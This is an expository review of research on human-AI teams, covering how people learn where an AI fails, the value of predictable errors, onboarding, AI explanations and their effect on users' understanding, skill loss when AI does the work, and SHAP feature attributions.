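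Some boundaries are easier to learn than others. A boundary is parsimonious if it is simple to state. Bansal and colleagues write boundaries as lists of exceptions, each with one or more conditions that must all hold. Suppose an AI recommends patients for a hospital's special outpatient program. If it fails on old patients with high blood pressure and on young patients with low blood pressure, its boundary has two exceptions with two conditions each. It would be more parsimonious if the AI failed on only one of these groups.

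Stochasticity is the degree to which the boundary fails to separate the AI's errors from its correct answers. An AI that is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else has a non-stochastic boundary. If it is right about one in ten of those young patients, the boundary is more stochastic. Exceptions like these can arise because a simpler model gets some unusual cases wrong, because the outcome itself is partly random, or because the AI uses information that the user can't see. In the last case, the AI may be right about one patient and wrong about another who looks identical to the doctor.

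The number of features in the task also matters, because more features give the user more boundaries to consider. With three yes-or-no features, there are 12 possible exceptions with two conditions, such as "small and round", and with six features there are 60.

### A game with an AI called Marvin

In Bansal and colleagues' game, objects move along a production line and the player has to say whether each is defective. An AI called Marvin makes a recommendation. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which reliably gives the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and computing neither earns nor costs anything, so accepting makes money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time on that kind of object. The game chooses at random which objects count as defective, so players can't learn to spot defects themselves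 and can earn a high score only by learning when Marvin fails.

The researchers recruited 25 workers for each version of the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Over successive rounds, the average worker's earnings got closer to what a player with perfect knowledge of the boundary would have earned, so people learned.

One worker's record shows how slowly people could learn when Marvin was wrong. Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else, and the worker could see three features of each object. After accepting a wrong answer on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept trusting it on small blue ones. Several losses later, the worker learned to override those too, then slipped and accepted another wrong answer on a small red circle. The worker seemed to realize that color was irrelevant only after that.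 Most of the worker's bad decisions came before round 45.

This worker's early model of Marvin's errors was too narrow. A worker could also make the opposite mistake and distrust Marvin on all small objects. A needless check forfeits 4 cents, while a missed error loses 16, so a player who isn't sure how far a pattern extends should start by assuming the broader pattern.

Scores were lower when the boundary had two exceptions than when it had one, and they generally fell as the number of visible features rose. But adding conditions to a single exception raised scores, even though Bansal and colleagues' definition counts extra conditions as extra complexity. They attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. Having several separate exceptions therefore seems to make a boundary hard to learn, while a long description of a single exception appears to do little harm.

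The experiments on stochasticity had the clearest result. In some versions, Marvin was always right outside the pattern and wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. The share of workers who made the best choice rose over time in all of these versions, but more slowly when Marvin was wrong on fewer of the objects inside the pattern. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it, the share stayed close to 50% throughout. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, likewise reports that team scores fall much further when errors occur both inside and outside the pattern.

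Part of this failure may come from the payoffs. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the pattern earns 4 cents if Marvin is always right there, but an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent if it is wrong on 15% of those objects. In the second case, even a worker who had learned the boundary perfectly would have had little reason to accept Marvin's answers there and might have preferred the safety of the compute button.

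### How much accuracy is predictability worth?

We can also use the payoffs to calculate the value of predictability. Suppose 20 of 100 objects are small circles. One AI is 80% accurate and is wrong on exactly those 20. The other is 90% accurate, but the user can't see anything that distinguishes its 10 errors from its correct answers.

| What the user does | Average earnings with the 80% accurate AI | Average earnings with the 90% accurate AI |
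|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Computes the 20 small circles and accepts the rest | $3.20 | $1.60 |
| Computes everything | $0.00 | $0.00 |

An informed user earns $3.20 with the 80% accurate AI, from 80 right answers at 4 cents each. With the 90% accurate AI, the best policy is to accept every answer, which earns $2.00 (90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents). A user who doesn't know about the small circles earns nothing with the 80% accurate AI, so its advantage depends entirely on the user's mental model.

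The user can make some mistakes while learning and still come out ahead. Each small circle they wrongly accept costs 16 cents, so they would earn $2.08 after seven such mistakes, but fall behind with $1.92 after eight. A user who was too cautious and also computed 20 harmless objects would still earn $2.40.

More generally, let a right answer earn *g* and a wrong one lose *l*, let the predictable AI have accuracy *α* and the unpredictable one accuracy *β*, and assume that the user of the predictable AI knows its boundary. The two are worth the same when

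*β* = (*αg* + *l*) / (*g* + *l*).

With the game's payoffs and *α* = 0.8, this gives 0.96, so the unpredictable AI would have to be 96% accurate to match a predictable AI that is right 80% of the time. If the penalty for a wrong answer only equaled the reward for a right one, the figure would drop to 90% and the two AIs in the table would be equally good. With an even smaller penalty, the more accurate AI would be better. The argument for predictability is therefore strongest where errors carry a large penalty.

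It also assumes that the user can do something useful about the errors. The compute button always gives the right answer, and pressing it only forgoes the 4 cents the player might have earned. A real user who takes over from the AI may be slow or wrong. If players were charged more than 6 cents per press, the 90% accurate AI would earn them more in this example. Because players couldn't learn the task, the game also doesn't show the effect of the domain model, the user's understanding of the task, which people need in most jobs to correct the AI.

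Another limitation is that Bansal and colleagues tried to remove spam by discarding the data of workers whose scores were in the bottom quarter. Some of those workers were probably clicking at random, but a worker who tried and never found the pattern would also have scored badly. Discarding both makes boundaries look easier to learn than they were, and it shrinks groups that were already small.

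The experiments compared error boundaries of different shapes, but didn't test a less accurate AI against a more accurate one. Based on the reasoning above, Bansal and colleagues advise developers choosing between two models of similar accuracy to pick the one whose errors are less random. If that model is slightly less accurate, they suggest weighing the lost accuracy against an estimate of how much users would gain by making fewer mistakes about when to trust it. Bansal's dissertation shows mathematically that, in a simple setting, an AI trained to account for the user's mental model makes a better team than the most accurate AI. So a less accurate AI can make a better team in theory, but experiments with people have hardly tested this. As recently as July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

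### When one AI does many jobs

Marvin had one job and a handful of visible features. People now use a single AI for many jobs, and it may fail at easy ones while succeeding at hard ones. Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier. If people expect tasks that are hard for them to be hard for an AI too, a jagged frontier should be harder to learn and should discourage them from using the AI.

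To test this, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

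Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had watched the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had watched it fail on complex ones bid 25, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger difference, and now suggest distinguishing whether the frontier matches the user's expectations from how clearly the user perceives it. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can and can't do. In the experiment, both patterns of failure were equally clear because complexity determined both.

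This fits what Bansal and colleagues found, since an error boundary can be strange and still simple. But the bids measured how much people wanted to use the tool overall, not whether they could choose the right diagrams to give it, which is what a team needs.

The bids were also only 6 cents lower after five failures than after one, a surprisingly small drop. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had just seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 20 cents less. One possible reason is that they had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have thought the outcome also depended on them. Another is that people are slow to change their minds about an AI.

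Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people were slow to update their estimates of an AI's accuracy. In the study, 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and the AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task. Within a task, people's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose a user's initial confidence is equal to having seen the AI get 8 of 10 cases right, and they then see it get 4 of 10 right. Bayes' rule combines the two into 12 of 20, or 60%. A user who moves half as far would still think the AI was right 70% of the time.

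Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues would expect a rational user to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a company whose AI does well on one task may well build AI that does well on others. The slow updating is harder to defend. Someone who moves between several kinds of work in an afternoon may leave each one before they have a good estimate of the AI's reliability there, and Biswas and colleagues found that people's decisions to rely on the AI mainly followed their beliefs about its accuracy.

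### Telling users where the AI fails

Marvin's players lost 16 cents for each mistake that taught them where it fails. A developer who already knows about an AI's failures could tell its users in advance. Fixing the failures instead can be difficult. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) argue in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that developers can't edit neural networks like ordinary software, that correcting one failure may cause others, and that the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find. A later fix would also move the error boundary, leaving users with an out-of-date picture of where the AI fails.

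Cabrera and colleagues proposed behavior descriptions, short statements of how an AI performs on a particular type of case. They argue that a description should tell users whether and how to override the AI, be easy to remember, and cover only common or serious failures. They tested the idea on 225 people who sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, satellite images by type of landscape, or photographs of birds by species. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with a warning about the types of case where the AI was weak.

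Each person labeled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items from one group where it was weak and 1 of 5 from another, for a total of 22 of 30, or 73%. The researchers told participants it was 90% accurate, to simulate an AI good enough to be worth using.

People with the AI and the warnings scored about 14 points higher on the reviews than people without an AI, and about 8 points higher on the birds. On the birds they also scored higher than the AI alone, which is complementary team performance. On the satellite images, which people sorted about 90% correctly on their own, the two groups did not reliably differ. But the experiment did not show that the warnings themselves raised overall accuracy, because people with the warnings did not score reliably higher in any of the three tasks than people who saw only the AI's answers.

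The warnings helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse on these than people with no AI, but people who also saw the warning did not. On the reviews, participants gained by relying on the AI more when there was no warning, as if they took this to mean that the AI was likely to be right. They did no better on the reviews that carried a warning.

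Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the review warnings failed because people didn't know whether to override the AI. But a review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time on some type of review, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers on the two groups where it did poorly would have scored 26 out of 30, four more than the AI. Participants evidently didn't reason this way, and the bird warnings didn't require them to, because those warnings named the two species that the AI mixed up.

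### Teaching the boundary in advance

Another approach is onboarding, which teaches people about the AI before they start work. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) assumes that people decide whether to trust an AI by remembering similar cases. Its algorithm therefore picks a few examples that cover as much as possible of what people need to know, provided they generalize from them correctly. For each of nine examples, participants answered a question about a text, learned whether they and the AI were right, saw two contrasting examples that showed where the lesson stopped applying, and wrote down a rule.

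The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so the boundary between its strengths and weaknesses was about as clear as it could be. Even so, only 25 of the 50 people who went through the teaching wrote down the right lessons. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people when it was actually good at questions about musicians.

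Participants who had the right lessons scored about 63 out of 100 on a measure of how well their answers matched the correct ones, against about 54 for those who didn't. The lessons may not have caused this difference, because people who read carefully enough to find the pattern probably also answer questions better. On average, taught participants scored about the same as untaught ones (58.2 against 57.6). This comparison somewhat disadvantaged the taught participants, because only untaught participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

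Half the participants couldn't put the pattern into words, so the next version gave them a written description. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, recorded how people answered alone and when they relied on the AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in plain words, such as driving at night on a highway without much traffic. Participants worked through an example from each group, learned who was right, and then read the group's description and advice.

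When the task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road photographs, people alone were right 78.5% of the time and the AI 79.0%. People using the AI were right 77.2% of the time without onboarding and 82.6% with it, and those with onboarding were also faster. Showing the advice beside each photograph did not reliably help, either on its own or after onboarding. On multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5 as the AI, onboarding made no difference (74.4% with it, 75.0% without).

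In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method failed with a language model, starting with whether there was anything to teach. They judged a group of cases by its coverage (the share of all the AI's errors that fall in the group) and its error ratio (the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones). Marvin's small circles had 100% coverage and no right answers.

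The errors of real language models were much less orderly. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school math problems by the skill they required and set aside one skill on which accuracy was zero. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was wrong at least a third of the time on only one skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6%. Users could be taught these patterns, but most errors fell outside them, and the models still got many problems within them right. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, these are errors on both sides of the boundary, the kind that Marvin's players barely learned. Other ways of grouping the problems might capture more of the errors. Teaching users where a model fails is likely to get harder as models improve, because a model that is rarely wrong has few types of problem that it often gets wrong.

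Finding the patterns automatically was another weak point. Stringham and colleagues scored generated descriptions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched known weaknesses, with 4 counting as a strong match. The 2023 onboarding algorithm scored 3.25 at best. Simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored close to 4.

Stringham and colleagues also questioned the use of team accuracy to judge the teaching. In the 2023 experiment, people answered only 53% of the exam questions correctly on their own, so someone who knew that the AI was unreliable on a question often had no better answer to give. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people when they would use the AI, before and after teaching them about its weaknesses. Eighteen became better at deciding when to use it. Everyone saw the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group that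 went without the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question a second time.

The teaching also made participants worse at anticipating the AI's failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them, much like the participants in the 2021 study whose rules were too broad.

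Knowing how an AI fails can also make people less watchful. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) had 80 people decide where to put food and a generator in a storm-damaged city, with advice from two AI agents that were each right half the time. In one version of the task, the agents sometimes gave conflicting maps of the same hazards. Half the participants learned beforehand that this could happen and how it affected the maps. Those participants decided faster, looked at less information, agreed with the agents more often and reported less effort than the rest.

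Yet their decisions were worse on average than those of participants who knew nothing about the problem. Narayanan and Feigh attribute this to an "illusion of understanding" among the informed participants at the start, and to the uninformed participants noticing the conflict and checking more. Over the 12 tasks, the informed participants improved by about one point per task on a 100-point scale, and the others by about half a point. Narayanan and Feigh take this as a sign that knowing about the agents becomes useful with practice, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the informed participants learned faster.

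## What does working with an AI teach the user about the task?

Players in Bansal and colleagues' game could press a button to get the right answer, but most people who doubt an AI need a good domain model to find a better answer themselves. Holstein and Satzger propose building this model through data contextualization, which means showing users the patterns and background of the data. People also learn about a task by using an AI, whether or not anyone meant to teach them, and some of what they learn is false.

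### Showing people the data

Data contextualization can be direct or mediated. Direct representation shows the user the data, such as in a chart of how incomes are distributed, a table of correlations or a diagram of how the parts of a system relate. Mediated representation uses an algorithm to bring out patterns that a chart might miss. A clustering program can group similar customers, and an example-based display can show past cases that resemble the current one. A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "with ten more working hours a week, this person would count as a high earner".

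The benefit of data contextualization is clearest for newcomers. Someone guessing a stranger's income may know that the stranger works 60 hours a week but not whether people who work that much usually earn a lot. A chart can show them in seconds what a specialist learned over years. Holstein and Satzger add that the display has to fit the decision and must not overload the user. Data contextualization is also limited because their definition of the domain model includes knowing what causes what, while charts and clusters mostly show what goes together. The engineer in their example knew that someone had probably opened the windows, which she could not have read off a temperature curve.

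Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, ran the closest test of the idea. They asked 240 Americans to judge whether each of 12 people earned more than $50,000 a year, given the person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Participants first decided which cases to hand to an AI, then classified all 12 themselves. The team's score combined the AI's answers on the handed-over cases with the participant's own answers on the rest.

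The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group got no extra information. A second could open charts of the task data (data contextualization) showing, for each attribute, how many people earned more or less than $50,000. A third could open charts showing how accurate the AI was for each attribute. The fourth could open both.

The charts about income raised the team's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points over the group with no charts, and the charts about the AI raised it by 2.5 points, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Participants who had both sets scored 7.2 points higher than the group with no charts, a reliable difference. They did not hand over reliably more cases than that group, so they seem to have chosen better which cases to hand over. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people deciding whether to delegate have to compare their own ability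 with the AI's, and that the income charts helped them judge their own ability while the charts about the AI helped them judge the AI's. If so, the charts improved participants' complementarity-awareness as much as their domain model.

The income charts may have done some harm on their own. They raised participants' ratings of how well suited they were to a case by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Spitzer and colleagues' statistical model, the team was less likely to get a case right when the participant felt better suited to it, other things being equal. The higher ratings therefore slightly lowered the team's accuracy in the model, although Spitzer and colleagues count them as one of the ways the charts improved the team's results. The AI was the better judge on average, so a confident participant would sometimes keep a case that the AI would have got right.

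The experiment also did not show whether anyone's domain model improved, because participants could open the charts for every case and the researchers never tested them without the charts. Someone who looks up the income distribution each time may make better decisions but still know little about incomes a week later.

### Absorbing an AI's lessons

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) report two experiments on whether an AI's explanations change how people understand the task itself. They tested people after taking the AI's help away. In the first experiment, 607 online participants played investors, who chose whether to keep 10 units of money or lend it to each borrower. A borrower who repaid doubled the investor's money, and one who didn't left the investor with nothing, so lending made sense when repayment was more likely than not. The borrowers were real people who had already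 chosen whether to repay in an earlier study. Investors saw ten of each borrower's traits, such as patience, competitiveness and whether they had older siblings.

All participants made decisions about 10 borrowers without help, then about 20 with an AI's predictions, then about the original 10 again without help. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw colored bars showing how much each trait had raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment. The bars came from LIME, a technique that uses a simple formula to approximate an opaque model around a single case. Participants got no feedback on their decisions along the way, so the AI's output was the only evidence the study gave them about which traits mattered.

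The predictions alone had no reliable lasting effect on how much weight people gave each trait, but the explanations did. From the first round to the last, when the AI was gone, people who had seen the bars increased the weight they put on competitiveness by about 149% and on patience by 59%, relative to the change in the other group. The bars had marked these two traits as the most important. They had also shown that agreeableness, the trait people relied on most at first, hardly mattered. People gave it less weight while the bars were on the screen but went back to their old habit once the bars disappeared.

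The lesson made them worse investors. Both groups started out about 60% accurate. In the last round, the group that had seen explanations made the profitable choice 56.5% of the time and the other group 62.7%. Much of the damage came from decisions about very competitive borrowers. While the AI was available, people with explanations refused to lend to 46.5% of the very competitive borrowers the AI predicted would repay, compared with 21.2% in the other group. The bars correctly showed that competitiveness had lowered the AI's estimate, but the final prediction already took that into account, so participants in effect counted it twice.

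In the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 experts from the German real-estate industry to set listing prices for apartments that differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after eight practice estimates, the experts used sliders to state how much each attribute added to the price per square meter. Those who practiced alone changed these figures by €166 on average, and those who saw an AI's price predictions by €165. Those who also saw how much each attribute contributed to the prediction changed theirs by €299.

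Bauer and colleagues estimated that explanations pulled the experts' beliefs roughly a quarter of the way toward the AI's. An expert who thought a balcony added €1,000 and saw the AI value it at €200 would end up at about €800. The pull was about 50% stronger when the AI agreed with the expert on whether an attribute raised or lowered the price. This bias appeared only when experts were already confident in their beliefs. Explanations can therefore teach people who are unsure, but they do less to correct people who are confidently wrong. Bauer and colleagues ended the experiment with an apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different housing market, and report that explanations also affected people's decisions in such related but separate domains.

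Holstein and Satzger propose that reasoning transparency develops the information-processing model, and in support they cite Bauer and colleagues, who measured people's beliefs about borrowers and apartments. But those beliefs belong to the domain model. Explanations probably also affect how well users can judge the AI itself.

Users can learn false things from an AI's explanation. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. They classified 6 alone, then 12 with one of four kinds of support, then 6 more alone. The advice, written by GPT-4o and checked by the researchers, was always right, but some explanations were wrong. These pointed to features that were visible in the photograph but belonged to one of the other styles. Afterwards, participants described each style in their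 own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

| Support | Accuracy before | With support | After | Quality of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 61% | 51% | 57 |
| AI's answer | 52% | 88% | 65% | 62 |
| Answer and correct explanation | 59% | 93% | 73% | 60 |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 52% | 86% | 63% | 55 |

Spitzer and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task on their own. People who had seen wrong explanations improved by 11 points and were not reliably less accurate afterwards than any other group. The group with correct explanations was the most accurate afterwards, but it had also been the most accurate at the start, and its gain of about 14 points was no larger than that of people who had seen only the AI's answers. The main sign of false knowledge was in the descriptions,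 where the group with wrong explanations scored reliably lower than the group that saw only answers, though not reliably lower than the other two.

In the architecture experiment, people learned from correct answers to sort buildings by style, even when the reasons given were false. The false reasons mostly affected how people explained their choices. But the investors in Bauer and colleagues' study learned nothing measurable about the traits from predictions alone. This may be partly because their AI was sometimes wrong. Another likely reason is that participants in the architecture experiment could open a written description of each style, so they could use the answer to see which description fitted the photograph. A prediction that a borrower will repay doesn't show which of ten traits was responsible.

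Users can pick up an AI's mistakes. According to Spitzer and colleagues, Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people who worked on medical diagnoses with a faulty AI adopted its pattern of errors, which impaired their own work on the task.

### After the AI is gone

Psychologists distinguish performance, or how well people do while practicing, from learning, or what they can still do after a delay and under different conditions. Some difficulties in practice, such as having to recall an answer or find one's own mistake, tend to make learning last. An AI that takes over this effort could raise performance while reducing learning. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviews studies that tested people after the AI was taken away and argues that the results depend on whether the person or the AI does the mental work.

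The largest single trial in the review, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), gave nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics in the fall of 2023. According to Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, one group practiced with a chat interface much like ChatGPT, a second used a version designed with input from teachers to give hints instead of answers, and a third had only its usual resources, such as textbooks. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the trial covered about 50 classrooms and four 90-minute sessions.

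Fan reports that pupils who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems and 17% lower on a later exam without AI than pupils who never had it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users showed no detectable deficit on the exam, but Fan reports no exam gain to match the gain in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated what both groups had learned.

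Adults learning a new tool at work showed a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The library was for asynchronous programming, in which a program handles several operations at once. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, the assistant could see participants' code and write the correct solution on request. After a warm-up, participants had 35 minutes for the task and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz included finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written.

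The trade publication PPC Land reports that, of the 52 engineers, those who had used the AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who hadn't averaged 67%. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers later reviewed screen recordings and found that participants who stayed involved, for example by asking questions about the code, tended to retain what they had learned, while those who handed the work over to the AI tended not to.

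Other trials in Fan's review had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. The assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Across several trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people did better with assistance but then about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In the trial with the longest delay, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied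 with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways.

These results suggest that users may well learn more by asking for explanations and hints instead of answers, but most of the evidence is weak because participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. People who ask for explanations may be more motivated or already know more, so they might have learned more however they used it. Fan notes that no study in the review randomly assigned how much of the thinking participants did. Some trials did randomly assign the kind of help people received, which is the next best evidence.

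The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school is one example. Kumar and colleagues (2026) took the idea further by reversing the usual roles. In their trial, 968 people practiced communicating with empathy while the AI evaluated and guided them, so they had no way to skip the work. They improved by about 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured, the largest gain of any trial in the review. Communicating with empathy is a different skill from solving equations, though, and it may respond unusually well to practice with a critic.

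Making people think harder doesn't always help them, either. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students told directly what to change had roughly three times the odds of revising their work compared with students given questions meant to prompt reflection. Fan takes this to mean that novices can be overloaded as well as spared too much effort. But revising a text on instruction doesn't show that the student could now spot the same problem unaided.

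Two further experiments show the gap between performance and learning, though its cause is less certain. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who programmed with ChatGPT with 26 who programmed without it. On one task, the ChatGPT group took 5.9 minutes on average and the others took 11.4. But only 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of the others. On a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line of code is a narrow test of understanding, since experienced programmers often forget individual lines, but someone who can't recall anything about a program will have trouble finding its bugs.

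*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, while those who never asked solved 3.86. The researchers randomly varied what the help cost, but participants decided whether to take it, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often. Participants also did better with the AI than they could afterwards without it.

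Holstein and Satzger's framework allows for AI teaching people about a task, but it describes the user as someone who receives information. In these trials, whether a user learns from the same AI seems to depend on whether the user or the AI does the work. If that is right, a system that displays the data well may still not improve its users' domain models, because they don't have to interpret the data themselves.

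### When the team scores well and the person learns less

Someone might object that none of this matters as long as the team does well. Few people can find a square root by hand, and almost nobody misses the skill. Employers pay for working software, and if an engineer with an AI delivers it, a low score on a quiz taken without AI is weak evidence of how well the engineer does the job. The architecture experiment seems to support this view. Participants given the AI's answers got 88% right, compared with 61% for those without any help, so any sensible employer would want them to have the AI.

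But the AI in that experiment was always right, so the experiment could not show which mistakes its users would have missed. Catching the AI's mistakes is what lets a team do better than the AI alone. In ordinary use, the fact that a user has learned less can go unnoticed for a long time, because it lowers the team's score only on cases the AI gets wrong.

Learning from the AI does not necessarily protect against this. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who got 70 of the 100 cases right alone, learns until they judge every case exactly as the AI does. They now score 80 without the AI, an improvement of 10 points. But they get wrong the 10 cases that only they used to get right, so the team can no longer beat the AI. Vicente and Matute's finding suggests that people do drift toward the AI's judgments. To find out whether working with an AI has made someone a better partner for it,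 researchers would have to test them separately on the cases where the AI fails, because an overall score can hide the loss.

The objection is stronger for people who already have the skill. Fan distinguishes using existing expertise from forming new expertise, and notes that one person can do both, as when a professional learns an unfamiliar library. An experienced programmer who hands over routine code has less to lose than a student who has never written any. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some support from the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers between 2018 and 2025. A practice style that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those who had reached the teams of the two leading student contests. The elite programmers may have used AI to complement their practice, while others used it as a substitute.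 Practice styles were not randomly assigned, so slow improvement may also have led people to turn to AI.

The objection also gets stronger as AI improves. If an AI gets 99 of 100 cases right, a skilled user can correct at most one. That user's knowledge is worth keeping mainly where a single mistake would be very serious, or where the AI may be unavailable. But someone still has to establish that the AI is right 99 times rather than 90, and notice if that changes. People who learned the task only from the AI can't do this reliably, because they have no independent way to check its answers.

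Schools can't set the problem aside as easily, because their purpose is to teach the skill. Fan cites Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), who found in 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform that after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. Other things changed over the same years, so ChatGPT may not explain all of this. Fan argues that most systems now recording AI use could not detect a loss of skill across the population, because they record what people produce with AI and never test what the same people can do alone. Fan does not claim that AI is causing such a loss.

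## Does understanding how an AI reaches its answers help users catch its mistakes?

Someone who knows a task well can sometimes see that an AI's answer is wrong without knowing anything about the AI. Holstein and Satzger expect users to be even better at catching mistakes with reasoning transparency, which shows how the AI reached its answer.

Reasoning transparency comes in two forms. In the first, the model is simple enough for a person to read. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree with two questions. Applicants with a clean credit report get the loan. Those with a negative item get a smaller loan if they have fewer than three dependents and are refused if they have three or more. Anyone can follow an applicant through this tree, predict the recommendation for the next one, and notice that income isn't a factor.

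Most AI systems are too complicated for people to follow directly. A random forest, for example, may take a majority vote among 100 decision trees, each trained on a random selection of the inputs. A person can read any one tree but can't work out what all 100 will do together. Developers can instead add an explanation afterwards, using a second program that changes the inputs, records how the output responds and summarizes the pattern. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) point out in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that models people can read directly may be less accurate, while an added explanation doesn't affect the AI's accuracy but may oversimplify what it does.

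### What a feature attribution shows

The most common kind of added explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. SHAP, a widely used version, takes the difference between the prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs, using a game theory method for dividing a payoff fairly among cooperating players.

Suppose an AI estimates borrowers' risk of default, and its average estimate is 32%. One applicant has a negative item on her credit report and three dependents. The AI's estimate for her depends on which of these facts it receives, and SHAP averages over any that are missing.

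| Facts the AI receives | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 32% |
| Negative item only | 60% |
| Three dependents only | 24% |
| Both | 68% |

SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The negative item raises the estimate by 28 points if it comes first (from 32 to 60) and by 44 if it comes second (from 24 to 68), so its share is 36 points. The dependents lower the estimate by 8 points if they come first and raise it by 8 if they come second, so their share is zero. The user sees that 32 + 36 + 0 = 68.

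The lender learns that the credit report drove the estimate, and if he knows that the negative item is a clerical error, he can disregard it. But he could easily conclude that the dependents don't matter, when they raise the estimate for some applicants and lower it for others. The display that Chromik and colleagues built for their experiment leaves out any effect smaller than one point, so it would not show the dependents' effect. The lender also can't tell how far the estimate would fall if the applicant had a clean report, because that depends on how the AI treats people with clean reports and three dependents.

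Users may also mistake a feature attribution for a list of causes. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of which explanations suit ordinary users, every participant found feature attribution intuitive. One, thinking about her health, said it showed what mattered most to the AI, "so you could target the biggest factors". But a factor can help predict an illness without causing it.

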